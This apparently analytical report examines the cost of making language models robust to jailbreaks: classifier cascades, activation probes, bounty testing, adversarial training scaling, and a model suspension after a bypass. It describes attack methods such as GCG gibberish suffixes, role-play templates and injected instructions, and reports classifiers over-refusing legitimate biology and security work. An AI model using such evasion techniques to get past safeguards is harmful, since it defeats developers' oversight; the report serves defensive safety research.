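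These tricks also make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but two attacks of this kind lowered its score to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, a single classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. The design it was compared with used a very small model to read the answers. Using a Haiku-sized model instead made the safeguards 50% more expensive to run.

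The researchers counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with the answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by just over half. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier also got all eight, after 100 hours.

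The researchers then reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger, better one. The small classifier doesn't refuse anything, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. It was about a third the size of the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the large classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs roughly 1/3 + 1/10, or 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so it was the obvious part to replace.

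### Reading the model's own activations

The replacement uses calculations that the guarded model has already done. To produce each token, a language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

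Training the probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score an answer as the model writes it. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm towards 50% on the shared paragraph. The researchers' method gives most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without much penalty. They also average its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

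The probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to determine whether to block.

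| System | Model guarded | Running cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with automated tools and a lot of effort. It is encouraging when a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, but that doesn't show that none exists.

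### Forty times cheaper than what?

The paper's abstract reports a 40-fold saving relative to the exchange classifier, which cost 150 on the table's scale (150 / 3.5 is about 43). But the exchange classifier was an intermediate step that cost more than the 2025 design, which is 100 on the same scale. Compared with the 2025 design, the saving is about 29-fold (100 / 3.5).

The two papers came out about a year apart, so the yearly factor is also about 29, or 39 if the gap is counted as eleven months. Anthropic also says the new system adds roughly 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the old one, which is about a 24-fold drop. That comparison is looser because the 1% applies to Claude Opus 4.0 and the 23.7% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that costs more to run.

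The 29-fold saving breaks down into four changes:

- Judging the whole exchange multiplied the cost by 1.5.
- An updated classifier, running on more efficient software, divided it by 3.
- The first cascade divided it by a further 1.8.
- Replacing the cheap screen with a probe divided it by about 8.

The threefold saving looks most like the ordinary fall in the cost of capability, as newer small models and better software do the same job for less. It could well continue. The probe's eightfold saving can't be repeated, because the probe already costs almost nothing to run. Almost all of the remaining cost comes from running the Haiku classifier on escalated traffic, so further savings will have to come from a cheaper classifier or fewer escalations. Another 29-fold fall the following year is unlikely.

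The evidence that robustness improved while costs fell is also weaker than the table suggests. The final system received 198,000 queries, which turned up one high-risk vulnerability. At the 2025 design's rate, that many queries would turn up 3.7 on average, and if vulnerabilities occur at random, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. So the result is decent evidence that the cheaper final system is not much worse than the 2025 design, but only weak evidence that it is better.

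Anthropic also changed the test before running it on the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top bounty to $35,000 and shifted rewards towards universal attacks. It gave testers sample questions with their marking schemes, which should have made attacks easier to develop. It also stopped counting their queries against a credit allowance. That may have encouraged more casual attempts, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries even if the classifiers hadn't changed. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

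The guarded models differed too. The researchers think this had little effect on the comparison of the first two systems, because their earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The argument is weaker for the final system, since its probe reads the guarded model's activations.

Most of the fall in refusals came before the cheap system. Anthropic describes the cheap system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38% figure from 2025. But the researchers rebuilt the 2025 design for the new comparison, and that version refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The exchange classifier and the first cascade both refused less than the final system. Still, the final system refuses one request in 2,000, and a 29-fold saving with no increase in refusals over the old design is a real gain.

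All these figures cover only the compute used to run the classifiers. The defender's full cost also includes researchers' salaries, generating training data and testing. Those costs are largely fixed, so they are higher per conversation for a newcomer than for a company with a billion conversations. The running cost can fall 29-fold while the cost of having such a system at all falls much less.

### OpenAI and Google

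OpenAI reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning, 16% corresponds to an overhead of 16 / 84, or 19%, relative to all other compute. That is not far below the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 system, but OpenAI's safeguards cover many more subjects and also check images and video.

OpenAI built a similar cascade. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers flag content on the subject, and a reasoning model then checks that content against a detailed written policy. OpenAI's classifiers screen for topic, while Anthropic's screen for signs of harm. A topic screen is simpler to build, but it also escalates harmless content such as students' biology homework, so the expensive model has to process more text.

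A model that reads the policy each time also moves spending from training to inference. The developer can change the rules without retraining but pays for reasoning on every case. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says such models can be slow and compute-intensive, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. So a trained classifier is probably cheaper for a high-volume service facing a threat that changes slowly.

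Google's results support the idea that probes make monitoring very cheap. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that requested help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that used the prompted model only when the probe's result was uncertain did better than the prompted model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since put probes of this kind into production.

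The probes worked poorly on long inputs. Many simple probes average their scores over every token, so a short harmful passage in a long document hardly changes the result. New probes that use the highest score anywhere in the text worked better on long inputs, even after training only on shorter ones. Training on long documents gave similar results but raised training costs more than tenfold.

Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of attacks adapted to the defence. The ten-thousandfold saving on sorting ordinary requests therefore doesn't show that robustness became cheaper by the same factor. Anthropic's smaller figure is more informative because people tried to break each version of its system.

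### Who pays for the safety margin?

A developer can also make a model more robust without extra compute by lowering the score at which a classifier blocks a request, but the classifier will then block more harmless requests.

An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. The 2025 system for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points across all traffic but by 3.4 points on ordinary chemistry questions. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general knowledge test and 26% of those in a harder, graduate-level test. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so a developer can avoid some false refusals by using more compute.

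Anthropic made the opposite trade-off with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" at launch, and it told developers that it had tuned them for robustness first. Anthropic deliberately blocks some security work. It blocks malware development outright, and it also blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, which security professionals do every day, because it can't yet limit them to people it trusts. The safety margin also blocks a large share of low-risk requests, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other models can already find, and sometimes plain debugging.

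When a classifier blocks a request, Fable 5's service can pass it to an older model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of no answer. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, which counts individual requests, because a long session has many chances to trigger a classifier.

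For some kinds of work the cost is much higher. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56% in an independent test. If every blocked question counted as wrong, the classifiers blocked about 40% of the questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8, the fallback model, passed 17.6% of the rest. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. The overall loss was less than one percentage point because the fallback model was fairly good.

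Biology users fared worst. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic in effect accepted false refusals while it worked on a better one. By August it had rewritten the rules with expert advice, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The number of biology queries sent to a less capable model fell by about 85%, and people could again ask about their lab results. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still redirected, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development.

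The fall in cost looks large partly because the starting point was unusually bad. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it did not publish how many hours of attack the old and new versions withstood. Without those figures, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a less cautious one.

False refusals can also increase again as threats change. Anthropic uses classifiers to limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, and it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers to respond to new threats.

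Rising capability pushed Anthropic toward caution again with the next model, Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. According to its *System Card* (2026), the company chose a wider safety margin for security work because the model was better at it. Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch because Anthropic improved its classifiers and allowed searches for flaws in source code, but its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Claude Opus 5. Better classifiers let a developer protect a given model while blocking fewer harmless requests. But a missed attack on a more dangerous model can do more harm, so the developer gives up some of that reduction to be more cautious.

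## How much training compute and data does robustness need as models grow?

The 29-fold fall in the cost of running Anthropic's classifiers doesn't include the cost of training. In the best available measurement, a model ten times as large needed about four times as much compute to reach the same robustness. By this measure, defending a larger model takes a smaller share of its training compute. The amount of data needed can also be small, since a few hundred to a few thousand well-chosen examples can teach a model to refuse most similar requests. But in these tests the developer largely knew what kind of attack to expect. When the attack changed, more training of the same kind often didn't help.

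### Training against an attacker

The standard method is adversarial training. The developer looks for inputs that fool the model, trains it to respond correctly to them, and repeats the process on the updated model.

In ordinary training, the developer adjusts a model to minimise its average loss, a number that measures how far its responses are from the right ones. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a paper from OpenAI, give the adversarial version, which in simplified notation is:

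min over f of average [ max over t in T of loss(f(t(x)), y) ]

Here f is the model, x is an input, y is the right response, and T is the set of changes an attacker could make to x without changing y. For each example, the developer finds the most damaging change and trains the model to withstand it.

The search for damaging changes takes a lot of compute because the developer has to repeat it as the model improves. The developer also has to know T, and nobody can list every way of rewording a harmful request. Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to whack-a-mole.

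One common search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of gibberish to a prompt and improves it one token at a time. At each step, it shortlists promising replacement tokens, tries 128 of them and keeps the best. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each step takes about as much compute as running the model 131 times on the same text.

Changing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, takes less compute than changing the words themselves. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method of this kind as much faster, and reports that the robustness it produces carries over to jailbreaks written in ordinary text. Each step needs only one calculation of how the loss responds to the embeddings, which takes about as much compute as three runs of the model, so it should need roughly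 one-fortieth of the compute of a GCG step. The two methods may need different numbers of steps, so the saving over a whole training run could be larger or smaller.

### Larger models need fewer examples but more compute

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, was the first large public study of how adversarial training scales. It used two families of open-weight models: Pythia, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion. The researchers turned most of the models into classifiers for six tasks, including spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive and checking whether two passwords match. An attack succeeded if it made the model misclassify something it had previously classified correctly. Misclassification is much easier to judge than whether a chatbot's answer is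 harmful, and even tiny models can do most of the tasks.

Without adversarial training, size was an unreliable defence. Larger Pythia models were much harder to fool about film reviews, but on spam the attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. (Commercial chatbots show only a weak link between capability and robustness too.)

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers generated 200 new attacks on the current model and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, a mixture of attacked and clean ones, and strengthened the attack for the next round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given attack success rate, but each round took enough extra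 compute that they used more overall.

Attackers still had an advantage. Howe and colleagues compared the compute a defender had used for adversarial training with the compute an attacker then needed to succeed 2% of the time. For every model size, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the attacker's. As an invented example, if the attacker's compute grew as the square root of the defender's, quadrupling the defender's compute would only double the attacker's.

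The defender's position improved as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually win if this continues. That is possible, but the trend would have to hold well beyond the model sizes they tested.

The result describes how fast each side's compute needs grow, not which side needs more. On the spam task, adversarial training that used 0.001% of a model's pretraining compute (the compute for its initial training on text) cut one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. The attack used about a tenth as much compute as that adversarial training on each email. An attacker who has to start again for each input would soon use more compute than the defender, but one with a universal jailbreak would not.

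How much model size helps robustness also depends on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the compute needed to get Qwen2.5 chat models to answer half of a set of harmful requests. GCG took 20 times as much compute on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter one, though most of that increase came from running a model 14 times as large. GCG's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73% between the two models. Ready-made templates, such as role-play instructions, took only 2.8 times as much compute on the larger model, and their success rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

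### What an exponent of 0.60 means

In October 2026, Jeremy Canale, an independent researcher, used Howe and colleagues' public data to measure how much compute models of different sizes need to reach a fixed level of robustness (*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale, 2026). A model reaches the target when GCG attacks succeed at most 10% of the time on the spam task, the rate stays there at the next check, and accuracy on ordinary emails remains within two percentage points of where it started. The compute total includes the search for attacks as well as the training. Canale registered this method before looking at the results. He used eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, each trained twice, and all 16 runs reached the target.

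He fitted a power law to the defence compute, D:

D = a × N^α

N is the number of parameters, a is a constant, and α determines how quickly defence compute grows with model size. His estimate of α was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. Since 10^0.60 is about 4, a model ten times as large needs about four times the defence compute, with a range of 2.6 to 6 times across the interval. By the central estimate, a model 100 times as large needs about 16 times as much.

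Whether that is good news depends on how fast the developer's compute budget grows. All the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute is proportional to N. The ratio of defence compute to pretraining compute is therefore proportional to N^(α − 1). If α is 1, the ratio is the same at every model size. If α is above 1, the ratio rises with size until defence takes more compute than pretraining. At α = 0.60, the ratio is proportional to N^(−0.40), and it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

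The threshold of 1 is specific to this setup. If a developer doubles the training text whenever it doubles the number of parameters, pretraining compute grows as N^2 and the threshold becomes 2. If the exponent stayed at 0.60, that would be even better for the defender.

The other tasks gave lower estimates:

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Extra defence compute for a model 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
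| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |
| Password match | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |

Canale treats the word-length result as undetermined after correcting for having run several analyses. On the spam task, the compute exponent stayed below 1 when he tried stricter and looser targets. Larger models needed fewer training examples, and a model ten times as large needed about 38% as many.

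These exponents come from comparing models of different sizes, so they are not yearly rates. They suggest that a developer moving to a larger model doesn't have to use a larger share of its compute for this kind of defence.

The trend is weak evidence about today's leading models. The largest model in the analysis has about a ninetieth as many parameters as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and it sorts emails instead of answering questions. The training recipe also changed with size. To spend similar compute on each model, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest ones for 60 rounds and the largest for as few as five, and they strengthened the attacks more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the small models' compute requirements, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but their exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87.

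The exponent could also rise with model size, N. Suppose the training needed to fix one weakness grows as N^0.5, while another weakness needs a hundredth as much training in small models, but that amount grows as N^1.2. The second weakness will hardly affect a fit to small models, but it will need more training than the first in models a thousand times larger. Canale proves that when the total is a sum of power laws with different exponents, fits to small models always underestimate the exponent for larger ones. In his spam data, the exponent rises slightly with size, but the rise is not statistically significant.

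His own pilot study shows the same pattern more clearly, though for a problem other than jailbreaks. He trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to stop choosing answers that expressed dispositions such as power-seeking. The exponent was 0.48 over the whole range but 0.71 from 3 billion parameters up, which is closer to 1 but still below it.

### When the attack changes

Canale couldn't calculate an exponent when the defender trained against a weaker attack. Howe and colleagues had also trained models against RandomToken, which adds random tokens until the attack works. None of these models, at any size or on any task, got GCG's success rate down to 10%. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. A developer using this recipe could have used much more than the amounts above and still missed the target.

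Training models against GCG made them more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string of extra tokens in a different way.

But even a small change in the strong attack could defeat the training. The models had learned to ignore gibberish at the end of a prompt. When the researchers moved it to 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones lost much of it. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably robust. Moving the gibberish is an obvious change for an attacker to try, so a defender would need to include many such variations in training, and the figures above cover only one.

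In Canale's pilot, knowing what to look for helped far more than having more training examples. He planted a backdoor in five Qwen2.5 models, so that a secret trigger made them produce a fixed hostile sentence. If the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor at every model size. Without that knowledge, 4,096 examples of general safety training, at least 16 times as many, failed to remove it from four of the five models. However, jailbreaks work differently from planted backdoors, and the way he planted this one may have made it harder to remove.

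### How many examples does refusal need?

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. A few hundred examples, or about 3% of the total, made the models substantially safer. With too many, the models began refusing harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

More recent work has found that a small selection of training examples can also protect against jailbreaks in standard test sets. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), training on 40,000 examples cut attack success rates from 19–38% to 1–2.5%, and 700 selected examples did about as well. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that training on a quarter to a half of the available jailbreak examples usually worked nearly as well as training on the full set. However, Nasr and colleagues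 showed with published defences that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of robustness to attacks adapted to the defence.

The most detailed comparison is in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). To avoid collecting thousands of near-duplicates, the researchers used a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, many with a recognisable meaning, such as biological weapons or financial fraud. They chose 1,200 harmful prompts that covered as many safety-related features as possible for their length. They also had a language model write 1,200 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous enough to trigger a safety classifier, with answers that addressed the harmless part.

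Training on these 2,400 examples took 0.99 GPU-hours, compared with 11.5 for a larger set called TRIDENT and 289.2 for the 262,000 examples in WildJailbreak. On a Llama model, Li and colleagues' set gave better average results than WildJailbreak for both harmful answers and false refusals. The comparison with TRIDENT is less flattering. A 19,000-example version of that set let through an average of 2.0% of harmful requests, while Li and colleagues' set let through 4.4%. But the model trained on TRIDENT refused 49% of the harmless test prompts, and theirs refused 28%. (These prompts are meant to provoke false refusals, so the rates would be much lower in ordinary use.)

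More training data sometimes helped a lot. On one set of jailbreaks, the Llama model had a 33% attack success rate after training on a random 2,400 examples from WildJailbreak, and 15% after training on the full set. WildJailbreak draws on tactics that real users tried, so a small random sample probably misses many of them. Using all 19,000 examples from TRIDENT instead of a random 2,400 made almost no difference on the same test, because the smaller sample had already lowered the rate to 1.4%. The full WildJailbreak set didn't help a Qwen model on this test either.

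The kind of answer a model is trained on matters as well as the number of examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on refusal statements with training on explanations of why a request is a problem. Explanations alone led to fewer false refusals at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples, so adding more examples didn't make up for training on refusal statements.

A small final dataset can still take a lot of work to produce. Picking the best 700 examples out of 40,000 requires all 40,000 and a way to rank them. Canale's pilot did not count the work of finding the failures to correct, and for models with at least 3 billion parameters, checking the results took between 45% and 71% of the computing time. The 0.99 GPU-hours in Li and colleagues' comparison likewise covers only the last step.

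Later training can also undo some of a model's safety training. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Jailbreak templates worked on 50% of harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after training on people's preferences, and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A developer who keeps improving a model therefore has to keep testing its refusals, and may have to repeat some of the safety training.

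### Does robust learning need more data in principle?

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a theoretical argument that robustness can need more training data than ordinary accuracy does. It studies a simple problem in which a learner sorts points into two overlapping clouds. Each point has d coordinates, and each coordinate is weak evidence of which cloud the point belongs to. With the right amount of noise, a single labelled example is enough to sort new points accurately, because the errors in the individual coordinates mostly cancel out.

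Now let an attacker shift every coordinate by up to a small amount, ε. The attacker can push each one in whichever direction hurts most, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. To withstand this, the learner has to estimate the difference between the clouds much more precisely. The number of examples needed, n, grows roughly as

n ∝ ε²√d

leaving out a logarithmic factor. If the points have 100 times as many coordinates, ordinary learning still takes one example, but robust learning takes about ten times as many as before. No algorithm can avoid this, because the smaller dataset doesn't contain enough information.

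The result doesn't carry over directly to language models. In the same paper, the gap disappears in a second problem where every coordinate is either +1 or −1, because the learner can undo the attack by rounding each shifted value to the nearer of the two. Text is also discrete, so an attacker can't shift a word by a tiny amount. But the attacker can add or replace words, which rounding can't undo.

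The learner in the theorem also starts with no knowledge, while a language model has been trained on a huge amount of text before its developer trains it to resist attacks. That earlier training may supply some of the missing information. Howe and colleagues cite several studies in which extra unlabelled images made image classifiers more robust, and in their experiments larger models needed fewer attacked examples. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that ordinary learning also produces robustness, but it doesn't show how many jailbreaks a developer needs to collect. In the experiments above, the variety of examples seems to have mattered more than the number.

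### Paying for more reasoning instead

A developer could avoid some of this training by letting the model reason longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without adversarial training. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it answer 42. The attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained hidden instructions.

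Longer reasoning helped much less with harmful requests. An automated attacker that could reword its question got through within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguity than to weak defences. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which often left a question that OpenAI's rules allowed the model to answer.

People found o1-preview somewhat harder to break when it reasoned more. Forty testers attacked it at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three middle levels. Doubling the number of attempts needed is useful, but it is far from the near-zero attack success rates on arithmetic.

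Tests on open-weight models gave a similar split. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%, but Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests however long it reasoned. The developer pays for the extra tokens with every answer, so for Qwen3-8B the higher limit added cost without improving refusals.

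Long reasoning can make a model less robust if the attacker can read it, as anyone running an open-weight model can. A model may work through the harmful details before deciding to refuse. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the limit on reasoning length rose.

One explanation is that whether a model refuses is settled before it starts reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) could usually predict whether an open-weight model would refuse from its activations at the first token of reasoning. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. With reasoning on, three of the four models answered more harmless requests but also more harmful ones, while the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, answered fewer of both. The study used difficult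 harmful prompts and did not test jailbreaks directly, but there is little reason to expect reasoning to help more against jailbreaks. *REFLECTOR* (2026) reports that models with strong general reasoning remained highly vulnerable to two jailbreak methods, and that training on 1,500 examples of step-by-step safety checks made a model more robust.

Reasoning may work best combined with adversarial training. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested models that process both images and text against images altered to mislead them. Extra reasoning did little for a model with an ordinary image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. The same extra reasoning made the model significantly more robust after its encoder was trained on altered images. If this also holds for text jailbreaks, a model would need adversarial training first to benefit much from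 longer reasoning.

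## How much human work does robustness take, and can AI do it?

Protecting a leading model takes thousands of hours of skilled work before launch and a permanent team afterwards, and the figures that developers have disclosed don't show this work decreasing. AI is starting to take over tasks whose results a computer can check, such as generating attacks and trying out training methods. This could bring down the cost of robustness, because computing gets cheaper every year and an expert's time doesn't. But the best results so far are for prompt injections and small models, and people still decide what a model should refuse and how serious a jailbreak is.

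### Work before launch

A developer first has to decide what to block. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorted requests into four groups. The groups range from ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, which Anthropic aims to block completely, to debugging and installing security patches, which it tries to allow. The cases in between take more judgement. For example, security professionals regularly practise evading antivirus software, but Anthropic blocks help with this because attackers gain much more from it than defenders do.

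Some of these rules depend on what other companies release. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help find software flaws that other widely available models can find, but not flaws that only Fable 5 can find. When a competitor releases a better model, someone at Anthropic has to revise the rule, update the training examples and retest the classifier.

To train the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks from an automated red-teamer, a program that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic also hires crowd workers through outside platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but it doesn't say how many.

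The human testers needed realistic targets, so Anthropic wrote a set of attack tasks, from exploiting a known flaw to building a worm. It chose tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if a tester couldn't get Fable 5 to do one, the safeguards were probably the reason, rather than a lack of ability in the model.

| Testing of Fable 5's cyber safeguards | Amount disclosed |
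|---|---|
| Public bounty contest, up to June 5, 2026 | About 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours |
| Private bounty contest | 2,000 submissions, then hourly-paid testing |
| Trajectory Labs, an outside tester | About ten days |
| 10a Labs, an outside tester | About 20 hours |
| All testers, including governments and Anthropic's own staff | "Thousands of hours" |

None of this testing produced a universal jailbreak, though much of it used Claude Opus 4.8 behind very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5 itself. Attempts in the public contest averaged 36 seconds, so many were probably small variations on earlier ones. The contest's 1,000 hours may therefore be worth less than 1,000 hours of a specialist's time.

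Staff costs are harder to estimate. Anthropic doubled its safeguards team in the month before launch by moving people from other teams, but it gave no headcount. OpenAI used more than 100 outside red-teamers for GPT-4, according to VentureBeat. We can't infer a trend from the two companies' figures because Anthropic disclosed hours and OpenAI disclosed the number of people.

### Prizes and wages

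Prize money is easier to track. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for several leading developers, offered $40,000 in its first contest in September 2024, according to an announcement by Dziemian. In October 2026 it opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

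That is a 7.5-fold increase in 25 months, or about 2.6-fold a year, but the two figures are for different tasks. In 2024 contestants tried to jailbreak chatbots, and clever ones could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. The 2026 contest involves prompt injections against AI agents, which take more technical skill to set up.

Anthropic has also raised its top reward for a universal jailbreak. The reward was $15,000 for its first prototype, $25,000 in a program that covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*), and later $35,000.

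A developer pays nothing for a bounty that nobody wins, but testers who never win will eventually stop trying. After 2,000 submissions to the private Fable 5 contest failed, Anthropic began paying participants by the hour, partly to keep them interested. As a model becomes more robust, the developer may therefore spend less on prizes and more on wages.

The number of suitable testers may also be shrinking. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. The best performer on the company's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer with a knack for tricking chatbots. Gray Swan's online community has about 15,000 members, and Fredrikson thinks it would be shrinking if the company didn't work to keep them engaged. But he also thinks an undergraduate could become fairly competent without years of experience, so training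 could ease the shortage.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

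Amazon notified Anthropic of the finding. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The next afternoon the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to deal with the problem. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

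Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend and spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It also trained the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations of the technique. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after more than 18 days offline.

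Training the classifier was probably a small part of the cost. Anthropic also lost more than two weeks of sales of its best public model, and the dispute took up a good deal of its senior staff's time.

### How serious was the bypass?

Government officials thought the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic's attitude, calling the company "overly confident" and arguing that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, called the issue serious but thought it should be easy to resolve.

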